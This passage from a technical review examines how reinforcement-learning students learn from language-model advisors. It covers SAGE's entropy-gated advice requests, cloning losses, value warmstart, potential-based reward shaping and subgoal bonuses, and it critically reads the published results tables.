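H is 1 when all actions are equally probable and 0 when the student assigns all the probability to one action. If H is above a threshold, the advisor receives the current image and outputs one action, which the student takes. Otherwise the student samples an action from its own probabilities. A cache stores the advisor's replies, so an identical state never needs a second query. *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained a model of the teacher, which let the student reuse old advice in states that were similar but not identical.

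Bonetta and colleagues set the threshold to 0.75 on five tasks and 0.25 on two. With four actions, a student at the 0.75 threshold asks for advice until its most likely action has a probability of about 65%, if the other three are equally likely. At 0.25, it asks until that probability reaches about 93%. An untrained student gives every action nearly the same probability, so it asks in almost every state.

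### Separate losses for separate actions

PPO is poorly suited to learning from actions that the student did not choose. Here, its loss gives no incentive to raise an action's probability by more than 20% of its old value in one update. If the student gave an advised action a probability of 1%, the incentive would end at 1.2%. SAGE therefore records who chose each action, and applies the PPO loss only to the student's choices and the cloning loss only to the advisor's. The critic learns from both, because advised steps may be the only ones that reach a reward early in training.

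The adherence weight, which multiplies the cloning loss, stays at 1 throughout training, but the number of advised steps changes. The printed formula averages each loss over its own steps, so each advised step counts for more as advised steps become rarer. If the advisor chose 10 of the 512 actions in a batch, each of those 10 counts about 50 times as much as an action the student chose. The pull toward the advice in a given state ends only when the student becomes confident there.

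This split also delays learning from reward. While the student asks for advice at almost every step, PPO has almost no steps to train on. The student therefore first becomes confident by copying the advisor, and reward can change the copied behavior only afterwards.

### Weighting advice by its results

Cloning a mistake makes the wrong action more probable. It also lowers the entropy, which makes the student less likely to ask again in similar states. With the four-action threshold of 0.75, a student that has become 70% sure of the red key no longer asks about it, even if the advisor would now recommend the blue one.

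SAGE can therefore multiply the cloning loss for each advised action by

w = exp(A/τ)

where A is the estimated advantage of the action and τ is 0.5. Bonetta and colleagues cap the weight at 20. The advantage of 0.6 in the opening section's example gives a weight of 3.3. If opening the door had earned nothing, the advantage would have been −0.4 and the weight 0.45.

Good advice then pulls about seven times as hard as bad advice, but the weight is never negative, so the student still moves toward the bad advice. The filter also depends on the critic, which has no basis for telling good actions from bad until some attempt earns a reward. Until then, SAGE behaves much like plain cloning, so the filter doesn't reduce the weight on advice from an advisor that never leads the student to a reward.

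### Results on seven tasks

The students trained for 100,000 steps, or 40,000 in ALFWorld, and then acted without advice in randomly generated environments they had not seen in training. Each score averages the best test result from each of three training runs. Taking the best result hides any later decline, such as the one in the network-defence experiments.

In FrozenLake, the student crosses a grid without falling into holes. In EZPoints, it uses two playing cards to build a formula that equals 12, and loses points for illegal symbols. In CardMaze, it must pick the card that matches a prompt card's suit five times in a row, and a mistake resets the count. The best possible return is 10 on EZPoints and 1 on CardMaze. The next three tasks come from MiniGrid: fetching a named object, going to a named door and finding a gap in a wall of lava. The "oracle" is a hand-written program that replaces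 the advisor and gives correct advice, except in ALFWorld, where it sometimes fails.

| Task | PPO without advice | Advisor alone | SAGE student | SAGE student with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.103 | 0.697 |
| EZPoints | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 10.000 |
| CardMaze | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.663 |
| Fetch | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.122 | 0.456 |
| GoToDoor | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.147 | 0.268 |
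| LavaGap | 0.945 | 0.083 | 0.688 | 0.945 |
| ALFWorld (Gemma 3 as advisor) | 0.111 | 0.108 | 0.150 | 0.100 |

SAGE's only large gain over both PPO and the advisor is on CardMaze, where the advisor never succeeded and the student always did. Reward may not explain this gain, though. Bonetta and colleagues also trained a student with DAgger, an imitation method that has the advisor label every state visited in training and does not use reward. That student reached 0.993, probably because the advisor's mistakes were scattered and averaged out. If an advisor picks the right card 40% of the time and each wrong card 20% of the time, it gets five in a row on about 1% of tries. A student that learns to pick the advisor's most frequent choice gets every card right. SAGE's clearer advantage here is that it needed only about 13,000 queries, while DAgger needed 25,000.

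The other gains are small given that there were only three runs. On GoToDoor, the student beat PPO by 0.016, about the standard deviation between runs. On FrozenLake, the standard deviation was larger than the student's average score.

The advice hurt performance on LavaGap. PPO finds the gap without advice, whereas the SAGE student begins by copying an advisor that scores 0.083. Three other methods that learned from the same advisor scored lower than SAGE, between 0 and 0.19.

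SAGE queried the advisor on 1.2% to 13.3% of training steps in the six smaller tasks and on 26.9% in ALFWorld. These figures exclude cached replies, so the advisor chose the action on a larger share of steps. Most queries came early, except in CardMaze, where new combinations of cards kept the student uncertain for longer, and in ALFWorld, where the student asked at a nearly steady rate.

### Five million steps with a perfect advisor

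After only 100,000 steps, it is hard to tell whether advice leads to a better policy or just helps the student reach an equally good one sooner. Bonetta and colleagues therefore trained PPO and the student advised by the oracle for five million steps.

| Task | PPO without advice | SAGE student with oracle |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 0.003 | 0.997 |
| EZPoints | 0.000 | 10.000 |
| CardMaze | 0.007 | 1.000 |
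| Fetch | 0.137 | 0.470 |
| GoToDoor | 0.180 | 0.283 |
| LavaGap | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Fifty times as much practice barely improved PPO on the first three tasks. Good advice therefore did more than save time. It led the student to rewards that PPO seldom or never found. The experiment used only the oracle, so it does not show whether a flawed advisor would have the same lasting effect.

The longer runs also cast doubt on Bonetta and colleagues' explanation for the oracle's earlier result on CardMaze. After 100,000 steps, the oracle's student averaged only 0.663, less than Qwen's student, and they suggest that the oracle's perfectly consistent advice made its student overfit. But the average and standard deviation match two nearly perfect runs and one complete failure, and all three longer runs reached 1.000.

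On Fetch and GoToDoor, the student scored far below perfect even with a perfect advisor, possibly because it didn't know its goal. The advisor's prompt names the object or door, but the paper's list of settings gives the student a text encoder only in ALFWorld. Another passage, however, includes task text among the student's inputs. Guessing among GoToDoor's four doors would succeed a quarter of the time, close to the student's 0.283. Not knowing the goal would also help explain why Qwen outscored its own student on Fetch by 0.310 to 0.122. In that case, a stronger pull toward the advice would not have closed the gap.

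### An advisor's score and its usefulness

Bonetta and colleagues repeated the experiments with a different vision-language model, Gemma 3, and with an advisor that picks actions at random.

| Task | Gemma alone | Gemma's student | Random advisor's student |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 0.000 | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| EZPoints | −3.400 | 10.000 | 0.000 |
| CardMaze | 0.670 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Fetch | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
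| GoToDoor | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.115 |
| LavaGap | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

On EZPoints, choosing the advisor by its own score would have led to the worse student. Qwen scored 0.175 and Gemma scored −3.4, but the student advised by Gemma solved the task every time, while the one advised by Qwen never solved it.

An advisor's own score depends on completing whole attempts, so an advisor that chooses correctly 80% of the time succeeds in only 11% of attempts at a task that needs ten correct actions in a row. A student can still learn from such an advisor, because the advice sometimes leads to a reward and most of the copied actions are right. On FrozenLake, Gemma often moved toward the goal without reaching it, and its student did slightly better than Qwen's. In the MiniGrid tasks, Gemma often misunderstood what the actions do, and its students learned little.

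The score can also mix different kinds of error. On EZPoints, an advisor can lose many points for illegal symbols and still often recommend the correct next symbol. A more useful test would measure how often following the advice leads to a reward in the states where the student asks for it.

SAGE cannot make worthless advice useful. With a random advisor, it never clearly outperformed PPO, and on LavaGap the random advice reduced the score from 0.945 to zero. Gemma's advice did the same, so a real model can be as harmful as random advice. Asking only when uncertain gives the student little protection here, because every untrained student is uncertain.

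### Removing the cloning and the weights

When Bonetta and colleagues removed the cloning loss, the student still followed advice during training but learned almost nothing. Its score fell from 1.000 to 0 on CardMaze and from 0.688 to 0 on LavaGap. Even the student advised by the oracle scored 0 on four of the six tasks, 0.020 on Fetch and −3.037 on EZPoints. The paper concludes that the student has to learn directly from the advised actions, because being led to rewards by the advisor is not enough.

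That is true of SAGE, but the split between the two losses makes it almost inevitable. PPO does not train on advised steps, and an untrained student asks for advice nearly everywhere. Without cloning, very little can lower the student's entropy, so it keeps asking and PPO has hardly any data to learn from. This would explain why the student failed on LavaGap, which PPO solves without help. The result does not show that cloning works better than other ways of learning from advised steps. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Selective Vision-Language Model Supervision* (Merler, Bonetta and Magnini, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method by three of the same researchers. That version had no separate cloning loss and still trained more steadily than PPO on FrozenLake. Bonetta and colleagues caution that the student in such a system can become more confident without getting better at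 the task.

Removing the advantage weights made no consistent difference. The scores with and without them were 0.103 and 0.180 on FrozenLake, 0.147 and 0.160 on GoToDoor, and 0.688 and 0.670 on LavaGap, and these differences are all within the variation between runs. On LavaGap, where imitating Qwen clearly did harm and a filter should have helped most, the weights recovered almost none of the loss. They were also in use when advice from Gemma and the random advisor reduced the score to zero. Bonetta and colleagues accordingly treat the weighting as optional, and their experiments give no evidence that it protects the student from bad advice.

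Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, tested a stricter filter that let a student carry out an advised action only if the student estimated its value to be close to that of the best available action. When they deliberately corrupted some of the advice, the filter blocked about half of the corrupted actions but also about a third of the correct ones. With half of the advice corrupted, students earned slightly more reward without the filter.

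### Whether entropy measures the need for help

Entropy measures how evenly a student spreads its probability across actions, not how much it would gain from advice. In LavaGap, four of the seven actions are useless, including picking up and dropping objects. A student that has ruled out those four but has no idea whether to turn left, turn right or go forward has a normalised entropy of log 3 / log 7, or 0.56. This is below the threshold of 0.75, so it doesn't ask. A student can also ask for advice it doesn't need. If two of four moves are equally good and it splits its probability evenly between them, its normalised entropy is 0.5, so it asks when the threshold is 0.25.

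The right threshold also varies by task. On CardMaze, values between roughly 0.05 and 0.45 worked well, but the threshold was 0.75 on most of the other tasks. *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead sets the threshold at a percentile of recent scores, so it adapts to each task, but someone still has to choose the percentile.

More elaborate measures of uncertainty do not always add information. Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, tested a finished PPO student on FrozenLake and let it consult a language model while it acted. They ran the student's network 100 times per state, switching off random parts of it each time. From these runs they calculated one score for lack of experience and another for ambiguity in the state itself:

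- Lack of experience is the average KL divergence from each run's action probabilities to their mean.
- Ambiguity is the average entropy of the individual runs.

They then added the two scores and compared the sum with a threshold. But the sum is exactly the entropy of the mean probabilities, so the test no longer distinguishes between the two scores and is nearly the same as SAGE's.

The best threshold in the SAGE experiments depended on the advisor. Language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters needed thresholds above 0.9, which kept out most of their unreliable advice. The 72-billion-parameter model worked with a threshold of 0.12 on one map size, where the student consulted it at nearly every step. The threshold evidently compensated for the advisor's faults as well as the student's.

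Separating the two kinds of uncertainty could help. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the student several output heads that each estimate future reward, and measures how much their estimates differ for the action the student intends to take. If all the heads give two actions the same estimate, the student has no reason to ask for advice, even if its entropy is high.

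Measuring a student's uncertainty will not catch the mistakes it makes confidently. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020) showed this in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* by introducing a competent teacher 25,000 steps into a 100,000-step training run. By then, students that asked for advice when uncertain had settled on poor policies, and they failed to learn from the teacher. Students did learn from the late teacher under the paper's own method, which counts a state as familiar only after the student has received advice there or in similar states. A SAGE student that has cloned an error has a similar problem, but this method would not necessarily help, because the student has already received advice in that state.

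### Learning when to ask

A student can also learn when to ask for advice. *Enabling Intelligent Interactions between an Agent and an LLM* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes When2Ask, a system from several of the LLM4Teach researchers. A language model chooses among options, as in LLM4Teach, and a small network trained with PPO decides at each step whether to request a new plan. The network receives the task's reward, minus a penalty whenever the new plan is the same as the old one. Unlike SAGE, When2Ask still needs the language model after training.

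The table shows results for the room with coloured keys, averaged over 500 attempts.

| When the agent asks | Queries per attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| When an option ends or runs out of time | 2.0 | 43% |
| At every step | 62.0 | 49% |
| At random, on half of the steps | 23.8 | 81% |
| When the trained network chooses to | 3.3 | 83% |

Asking at every step took many queries and was unsuccessful, perhaps because the plan could change before the agent had carried any of it out. Learning when to ask succeeded only slightly more often than asking at random times, so its main benefit was needing about a seventh as many queries.

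*LaGR-SEQ* (2023) likewise trains a second agent to choose when to ask, and rewards it according to the quality of the language model's answer. Both systems account for the advisor's reliability, which entropy does not measure. But they need feedback to do this, and there is little of it when the student has never found a reward.

Shihab and colleagues tried to estimate the value of advice before asking for it. Their program predicts the advisor's possible replies, works out what the student would do after each, and asks only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of a query by a safety margin. They tested it over 20 training runs on BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with written instructions. On the task of going to an object, students scored 0.093 if they never asked and 0.056 if they always asked. Asking when uncertain gave 0.087 with 557 queries, and asking by predicted value gave 0.122 with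 75. On a second task, no method beat never asking.

They then compared the predicted-value method with a simple schedule that used the same number of queries early on. The two scored 0.116 and 0.106 on the first task, a gap well within the margin of error. The benefit seems to have come from asking only a few times, with no clear gain from choosing the moments carefully. Bonetta and colleagues did not compare SAGE with a schedule that used the same number of queries. Since most of SAGE's queries also came early on most tasks, a short period of advice at the start of training might have worked as well as the entropy test.

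## Using advice without an imitation loss

When Bonetta and colleagues removed the cloning loss from SAGE, the student learned almost nothing, probably because PPO did not train on the advised steps. Other systems use a language model's advice without training the student to copy it. The advice can set the student's initial estimates of which states are promising, add to its reward, or be included in its input alongside its observations. The student is then not penalized for disagreeing with the advisor, although bad advice can still do harm in other ways.

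### Starting from the advisor's values

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Anurag Kadkol and Lawson Wong had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write the advice as a short program of if-then rules, such as picking up a key that lies directly ahead. They watched each program run and described any faults to the model. The program for an empty room needed no corrections, and the one for the longest task took about six rounds of them.

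The student is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q(o, a), the expected return from taking action a after observing o. Kadkol and Wong trained the student on the program's successful attempts before it began to practise. Those attempts contain only the program's actions, so the student started out reproducing those actions, including the mistakes.

Their other method, value warmstart, gives the student no preference among actions. It has four steps:

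1. Run the program for 200 attempts, keep the failures as well as the successes, and train a network to clone its actions.
2. Freeze the clone and let it play another 200 attempts.
3. Work out the return that followed each moment in those attempts, and train a critic V(o) to predict it.
4. Copy the critic into the student's network, so that Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a.

The method uses a clone because the program can read the full state of the rooms, while the student sees only part of them. The critic should estimate what an agent with the student's limited view can achieve. The student never trains on the cloning loss.

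A student with no preferred action can still benefit from these values. Suppose V is 0.5 where the student stands, 0.6 one step closer to the key and 0.4 one step further away. Every action there starts with an estimate of 0.5. DQN moves an action's estimate towards the reward plus the discounted best estimate in the next state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 0.594 for the step forward and 0.396 for the step back. After trying each once, the student prefers the step forward, even though it has earned no reward.

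The advice also guides exploration. At the start of training, the student takes its own preferred action half the time, a random action a quarter of the time and the advised action a quarter of the time. The random and advised shares each shrink to 2.5% over the first fifth of training and then stay there. DQN can also learn from the random and advised actions, so it avoids the difficulty that PPO had in SAGE.

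### Damaging one skill at a time

Kadkol and Wong tested value warmstart on a MiniGrid task in which the student must find a key, unlock a door, put the key down and fetch a box from the next room. They began with a program that solved the task and divided it into eight sub-skills. They replaced one or two of five sub-skills with random actions and trained students on each damaged program, with five runs per variant. Unaided DQN stayed near zero throughout.

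| Sub-skill replaced by random actions | Return of the damaged program alone | Student's return after value warmstart |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Picking up the key | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Walking to the door | about 0.56 | similar, after a short delay |
| Finding the box | about 0.2 | similar only near the end of training |

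An agent acting at random in front of a door soon opens it, so this kind of damage has little effect there. But finding the box takes many correct moves in a row. It also comes late in the task, so the clone probably completed few attempts, leaving the critic few successes to learn from.

Most students with two damaged sub-skills reached a high return within 1 to 1.5 million steps. The slowest were those whose damaged sub-skills were walking to the door and finding the box. Their return levelled off at about 0.6, with large differences between runs.

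Students trained directly on the damaged program's actions began with higher returns, but their returns fell to nearly zero between 500,000 and one million steps. By two million steps, those with one damaged sub-skill had recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7. Kadkol and Wong think that new updates overwrote the imitated behaviour before the student had learned anything to replace it. After value warmstart, students' returns started near zero and rose without collapsing.

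The lack of an action preference may not be the only reason, because the two methods also differ in how they estimate returns and whether they keep failed attempts. Both use the advice to explore. No run tried that exploration with an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the lead over unaided DQN comes from the starting values.

Random actions are also a mild form of damage, since they are sometimes right. A program that always fetched the red key would never open a blue door. Every return would be zero, so the critic would learn to predict zero for every state, and value warmstart would not help the student.

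Kadkol and Wong tested systematic faults with three sets of hand-written rules of differing quality, but only for the method that trains on the program's actions. In the task with the box, the worst rules might make the agent try the door before fetching the key, and the student trained with them levelled off at about 0.1. Students trained with either better set started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. On two easier tasks, all three sets led to similar returns within a million steps.

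### How a bonus changes the best route

A designer can also reward the student for completing the advisor's subgoals. The student then receives feedback long before it finishes the task, but the bonus can change which policy is best.

Suppose each step multiplies the value of later rewards by a discount factor of 0.9. A direct route earns a reward of 1 after three steps, so it is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. A detour earns the same reward after five steps and passes an unnecessary subgoal at step two, where the student receives a bonus b. The detour is worth 0.9⁵ + 0.9² · b, or 0.590 + 0.81b, which exceeds 0.729 once b is above about 0.17. A student that learns perfectly will then take the detour. More training would correct bad starting values, but it does not help here because the detour earns more under the new rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the longer route loses much less value, so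 a bonus of 0.02 is enough to make the detour worth more.

A bonus that the student can collect repeatedly is more dangerous. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it kept collecting the reward by riding in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

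### Extra rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which can be any guess about how promising the state is. For a step from s to s′, the student receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The student gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays it back when the potential falls. This is called potential-based shaping.

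To see why it works, take a route through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and discount the reward at step n by γⁿ, as in the detour example. The extra reward at step n is then worth

γⁿ⁺¹ · Φ(sₙ) − γⁿ · Φ(sₙ₋₁)

The next step subtracts exactly γⁿ⁺¹ · Φ(sₙ), so the potentials of all the states in between cancel. Only two terms remain:

γᵀ⁺¹ · Φ(s_T) − γ · Φ(s₀)

Every route starts in the same state, so if the potential is zero when an attempt ends, shaping changes the value of every route by the same amount and does not change which route is best.

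In the detour example, let the potential be zero until the student reaches the subgoal, 0.5 after that, and zero at the end of the attempt.

| Step of the detour | Potential before and after | Extra reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (reaches the subgoal) | 0, 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.3645 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.0365 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.0328 |
| 5 (ends the attempt) | 0.5, 0 | −0.50 | −0.2952 |

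The last column adds up to zero, so the detour is still worth 0.590 and the direct route is still better. A plain bonus of 0.45 at step two would have raised the detour's value to 0.955.

The result also holds when actions have uncertain outcomes. Klassen's slides show that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change. A policy that is slightly worse than the best one with shaping is worse by the same amount without it. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of added reward has this guarantee.

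A list of subgoals can be turned into a potential by counting how many the student has completed. Klassen gives an example in which an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. With n flags collected, the potential is

Φ = −t · (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag.

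Value warmstart corresponds to shaping with the clone's values as the potential. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), a note first published in 2003, compares two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards, while the other starts with the potential Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in state s. If both have the same experiences, each update changes their estimates by the same amount. If they also choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, as most agents do, they behave identically.

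The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action. In a neural network like DQN, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, so the two methods can have different effects. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for equivalence unrealistically strict.

### Language-model scores as potentials

A language model can supply the potential. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose asking the model to estimate, from 0 to 1, how close the student is to completing the current subgoal. They multiply this score by a constant c to get the potential. The scores can be wrong in any state without changing the best policy. Systems in which a language model writes an unrestricted reward function, such as Text2Reward and Eureka, lack this guarantee.

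Hounwanou and colleagues checked the result on a chain of three states with four potentials, one of which had values 10 to 20 times as large as the reward. Moving forward remained the best policy in every case. But their proof assumes that the last potential is discounted to zero, as it would be if attempts went on forever. Real attempts end, and any potential left at that point acts as a bonus. If the potential in the detour example stayed at 0.5 instead of dropping to zero at the end, the student would keep 0.9⁶ · 0.5, or 0.266. The detour would then be worth 0.856, more than the direct route.

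The numerical check includes a remainder of this kind. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the value of the best policy changes from 0.9 to 0.71, which is 0.9 minus the starting potential of 1, plus a remainder of 0.81. The remainder did no harm in such a simple chain, but it could in a task where attempts can end in several ways. Setting the potential to zero whenever an attempt ends solves the problem.

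Changing subgoals causes a similar problem. In the algorithm of Hounwanou and colleagues, both terms of the shaping reward use the subgoal that was current when the step began. Suppose the student has just picked up the key. The score for "pick up the key" is now close to 1, and the student has received a reward for raising it. The next subgoal is "open the door", and its score is close to 0. The following step subtracts the door's score instead of the key's, so the student keeps the reward it gained for the key. This amounts to a plain subgoal bonus, which can make a detour worthwhile.

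For the terms to cancel, the step that completes a subgoal has to use the new subgoal in its first term. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theory to potentials that change over time. With the scores described above, however, switching to the new subgoal when the student picks up the key would lower the potential from about 1 to about 0, so the student would lose reward for making progress. The best policy would stay the same, but learning might be slower. Adding the number of completed subgoals to the score, much as in the flag example, would prevent this drop.

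None of this has yet shown that a language model's scores help a student learn. Hounwanou and colleagues turned shaping off in their only RL experiment because it needed about two queries per step, which would have made training take weeks on their hardware.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers the best policy but not how long a student takes to find it. A misleading potential can keep the student away from the goal for most of its training. Wiewiora notes that the equivalence with starting values helps explain this risk. If the starting values are too low, the time needed to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they are optimistic, it grows only polynomially, at least when actions have predictable results.

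Even the ideal potential Φ, the true value of each state under the best policy, does not guarantee fast learning. With this potential, the best action in every state has a shaped value of zero, and all worse actions have negative values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined this case on a 25 by 25 grid. If the student's estimates also start at zero, trying the best action leaves its estimate at zero, so the student cannot distinguish it from actions it hasn't tried. If the estimates start slightly below zero, the estimate for the first good action it tries rises above the others, and the student keeps choosing that action.

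Shaping can help PPO only while the critic is inaccurate, as it is early in training. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both the value of an action and the average value of the state, so the advantage does not change. With an accurate critic, PPO's updates would therefore be the same with or without shaping.

Training also often stops before the student has found the best policy. In the network-defence experiments, PPO moved away from a policy that scored higher than the one it ended with. When the student doesn't reach the best policy, the potential may affect which policy it ends with, and the theorem does not cover that.

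### Subgoal bonuses in practice

Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues (2024), in *Words as Beacons*, used a plain bonus, which the student could earn only once for each subgoal in the plan. At the start of an attempt, the advisor receives the full map of a MiniGrid task and lists the subgoals in order. Completing one earns

0.2 · (1 − t_g / t_max)

where t_g is the number of steps the student took to reach the subgoal and t_max is the maximum length of an attempt. A subgoal that takes 50 steps out of a possible 500 earns 0.18.

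A bonus of this size can make a long detour worth more than the direct route. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues used, a bonus of 0.2 at step two would make a route of up to 25 steps worth more than the direct route of three. The bonus does no harm if the plan is right, because the best route passes the key and the door anyway. If the plan is wrong, the bonus may reward the student for going somewhere useless. The researchers kept the weight at 0.2 because larger values made students rely too heavily on the accuracy of the subgoals.

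The researchers collected plans from three language models for 1,000 layouts of each task, and the accuracy of the plans varied widely. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, named the right object in 98% of subgoals for a small task with a key and a locked door. In a maze with a blocked door, it named the right object in 49% of subgoals, and none of its 1,000 plans was completely correct. The researchers then used a program that produced errors at the measured rates, to avoid querying the models throughout training.

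Students with these subgoals needed up to 30 to 200 times fewer training steps than AMIGo and L-AMIGo, two earlier systems with teachers that set goals. Much of that advantage may come from the language models' general knowledge and access to the whole map, since the older teachers had to learn from scratch which goals were useful.

In the largest task with a key, the student with the least accurate advisor learned fastest. That advisor, DeepSeek-coder, named the right object 76% of the time, compared with 93% for Llama and 96% for Qwen. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues suspect that its wrong subgoals were often closer to the student than the right ones, which would have let the student earn small bonuses early and learn that reaching subgoals brings reward.

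*Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tests different rules for awarding the bonus. The student plays Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting iron or defeating a zombie. Several language-model calls propose, criticise and revise a plan of three subgoals, using a graph that shows which subgoals depend on others. A language model built this graph from the game's documentation and code. The student is given the plan and receives a bonus the first time it completes each subgoal.

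The scores below combine the success rates for all 22 achievements into a number between 0 and 100, after one million training steps.

| Version | Score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 17.6 (1.2) |
| No bonus | 16.1 (1.1) |
| Bonus every time the student completes a subgoal | 15.5 (1.4) |
| Plan picked at random from the proposals | 14.0 (1.4) |
| No information about the game for the planner | 13.1 (1.8) |

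Giving the bonus every time did no better than giving none. Fan and colleagues explain that the student may repeat an easy subgoal instead of attempting harder ones. The differences between the three bonus rules are not much larger than the standard deviations, so they are weak evidence. The quality of the plans seems to have mattered more than the choice of rule.

Giving a bonus only once can still change the best policy, as the detour above shows, although the paper argues otherwise. The student can also receive a bonus again if a new plan contains a subgoal it has already completed. Crafter reduces the risk because nearly all the subgoals are achievements that the game rewards, so the bonus mostly encourages things the student should do anyway.

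### Plans as an input

The remaining option is to show the student the plan and let it learn from reward whether to follow it. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues tested the effect of this separately from that of the bonus. Students that saw Llama's subgoals but earned no bonus learned two of the tasks with shorter distances to the reward and failed on those with longer distances. Students that earned the bonus without seeing the subgoals learned about as well as students given both, and did not need the language model after training.

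This result occurs because an untrained network does not associate an input that represents a key with walking towards a key. It can learn that association only from reward, which is scarce in these tasks.

Advice about the next move is simpler to use. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann (2025) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for a move every five steps and added that move to the student's input as a hint. Another input indicates whether a hint is available. The student trains with ordinary PPO, and no part of the loss or reward depends on whether it follows the hint. The table shows success rates after training on three BabyAI tasks. The perfect hints in the table come from a planning program.

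| Task | No hints | Llama's hints every 5 steps | Llama's hints every 10 steps | Perfect hints every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a particular door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 74.3% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object at a described location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 18.9% | 42.1% |

On the easiest task, the hints mainly sped up learning. Students reached a 50% success rate after 120,000 steps instead of 1.08 million. On the hardest task, the hints raised the final success rate by 12.3 percentage points.

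Part of that gain may come from the hints revealing the task to the student. The language model's prompt included the instruction, such as which object to pick up, but the students in the table did not receive it. When Jain and Grossmann gave the students the instruction, the success rate on the hardest task was 20.4% with hints and 15.9% without, a gain of only 4.5 points. The paper does not report how much results varied between training runs, so some of this difference could be chance.

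Jain and Grossmann write that students learn to ignore incorrect hints, but they did not train any students with deliberately wrong ones. In a sample of 30 hints they checked by hand, 73% matched the best move. Students given these hints never did worse than students without hints, which fits the claim but does not establish it. On the door task, Llama's hints added less than one point, while perfect hints added 22. The students may have ignored Llama's hints, or followed them and lost as much from the bad ones as they gained from the good ones, and the success rate does not show which. A control with random hints, like the random advisor in the SAGE experiments, would at least have shown whether students can ignore advice that is always useless.

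Ignoring only the wrong hints is harder, because the student has to recognise them. It might learn to disregard "go forward" when it faces a wall. But if 73% of hints are right and the student can't tell from what it observes which ones are wrong, it gets the most reward by following them all. Being free to ignore hints then protects it from the wrong ones no better than a strong adherence loss would.

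The experiment also does not show how much students come to depend on the hints. They had to act without one on four steps out of five, so they did not rely on constant advice. But Jain and Grossmann report no test in which they removed the hints entirely after training. A designer could easily run one by setting the availability input to "no hint" for whole attempts and comparing the success rates. Without such a test, we cannot rule out that students still need the language model after training, with its cost and delay.

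A student can also come to depend on the quality of the advice. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues included the language models' typical errors in training, partly because they expected a student trained on perfect subgoals to do worse when a real model later made mistakes.

Jain and Grossmann also tried subgoals as hints, such as "go next to", and report no improvement even when the planning program supplied the subgoals. The caption of the accompanying graph appears to state the opposite. They show this result for the task of going to an object, where the subgoal would hardly change, so the student would learn little from it.

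Hounwanou and colleagues came closest to testing a useless plan, though by accident. Their student saw the current subgoal, and a program moved on to the next one when it detected that the student had finished. But the language model wrote subgoals such as "Turn left to face east again", which the program could not match to any event in the game. The program never moved to the next subgoal in three training runs, so students kept seeing instructions unrelated to their progress. They succeeded in 9.3% of attempts (confidence interval 0% to 14.3%), compared with 28.1% (4.8% to 65.2%) for PPO without a plan. The intervals overlap and the runs lasted only 30,000 steps, so the useless input may have done no harm.

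## Language models as students of stronger models

So far, the student has usually been a small network choosing among a limited set of moves. When the student is itself a language model, each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the text so far. The student may choose among about 150,000 tokens at each step, and one mathematics problem can take thousands of steps. At the end, a program called a checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't.

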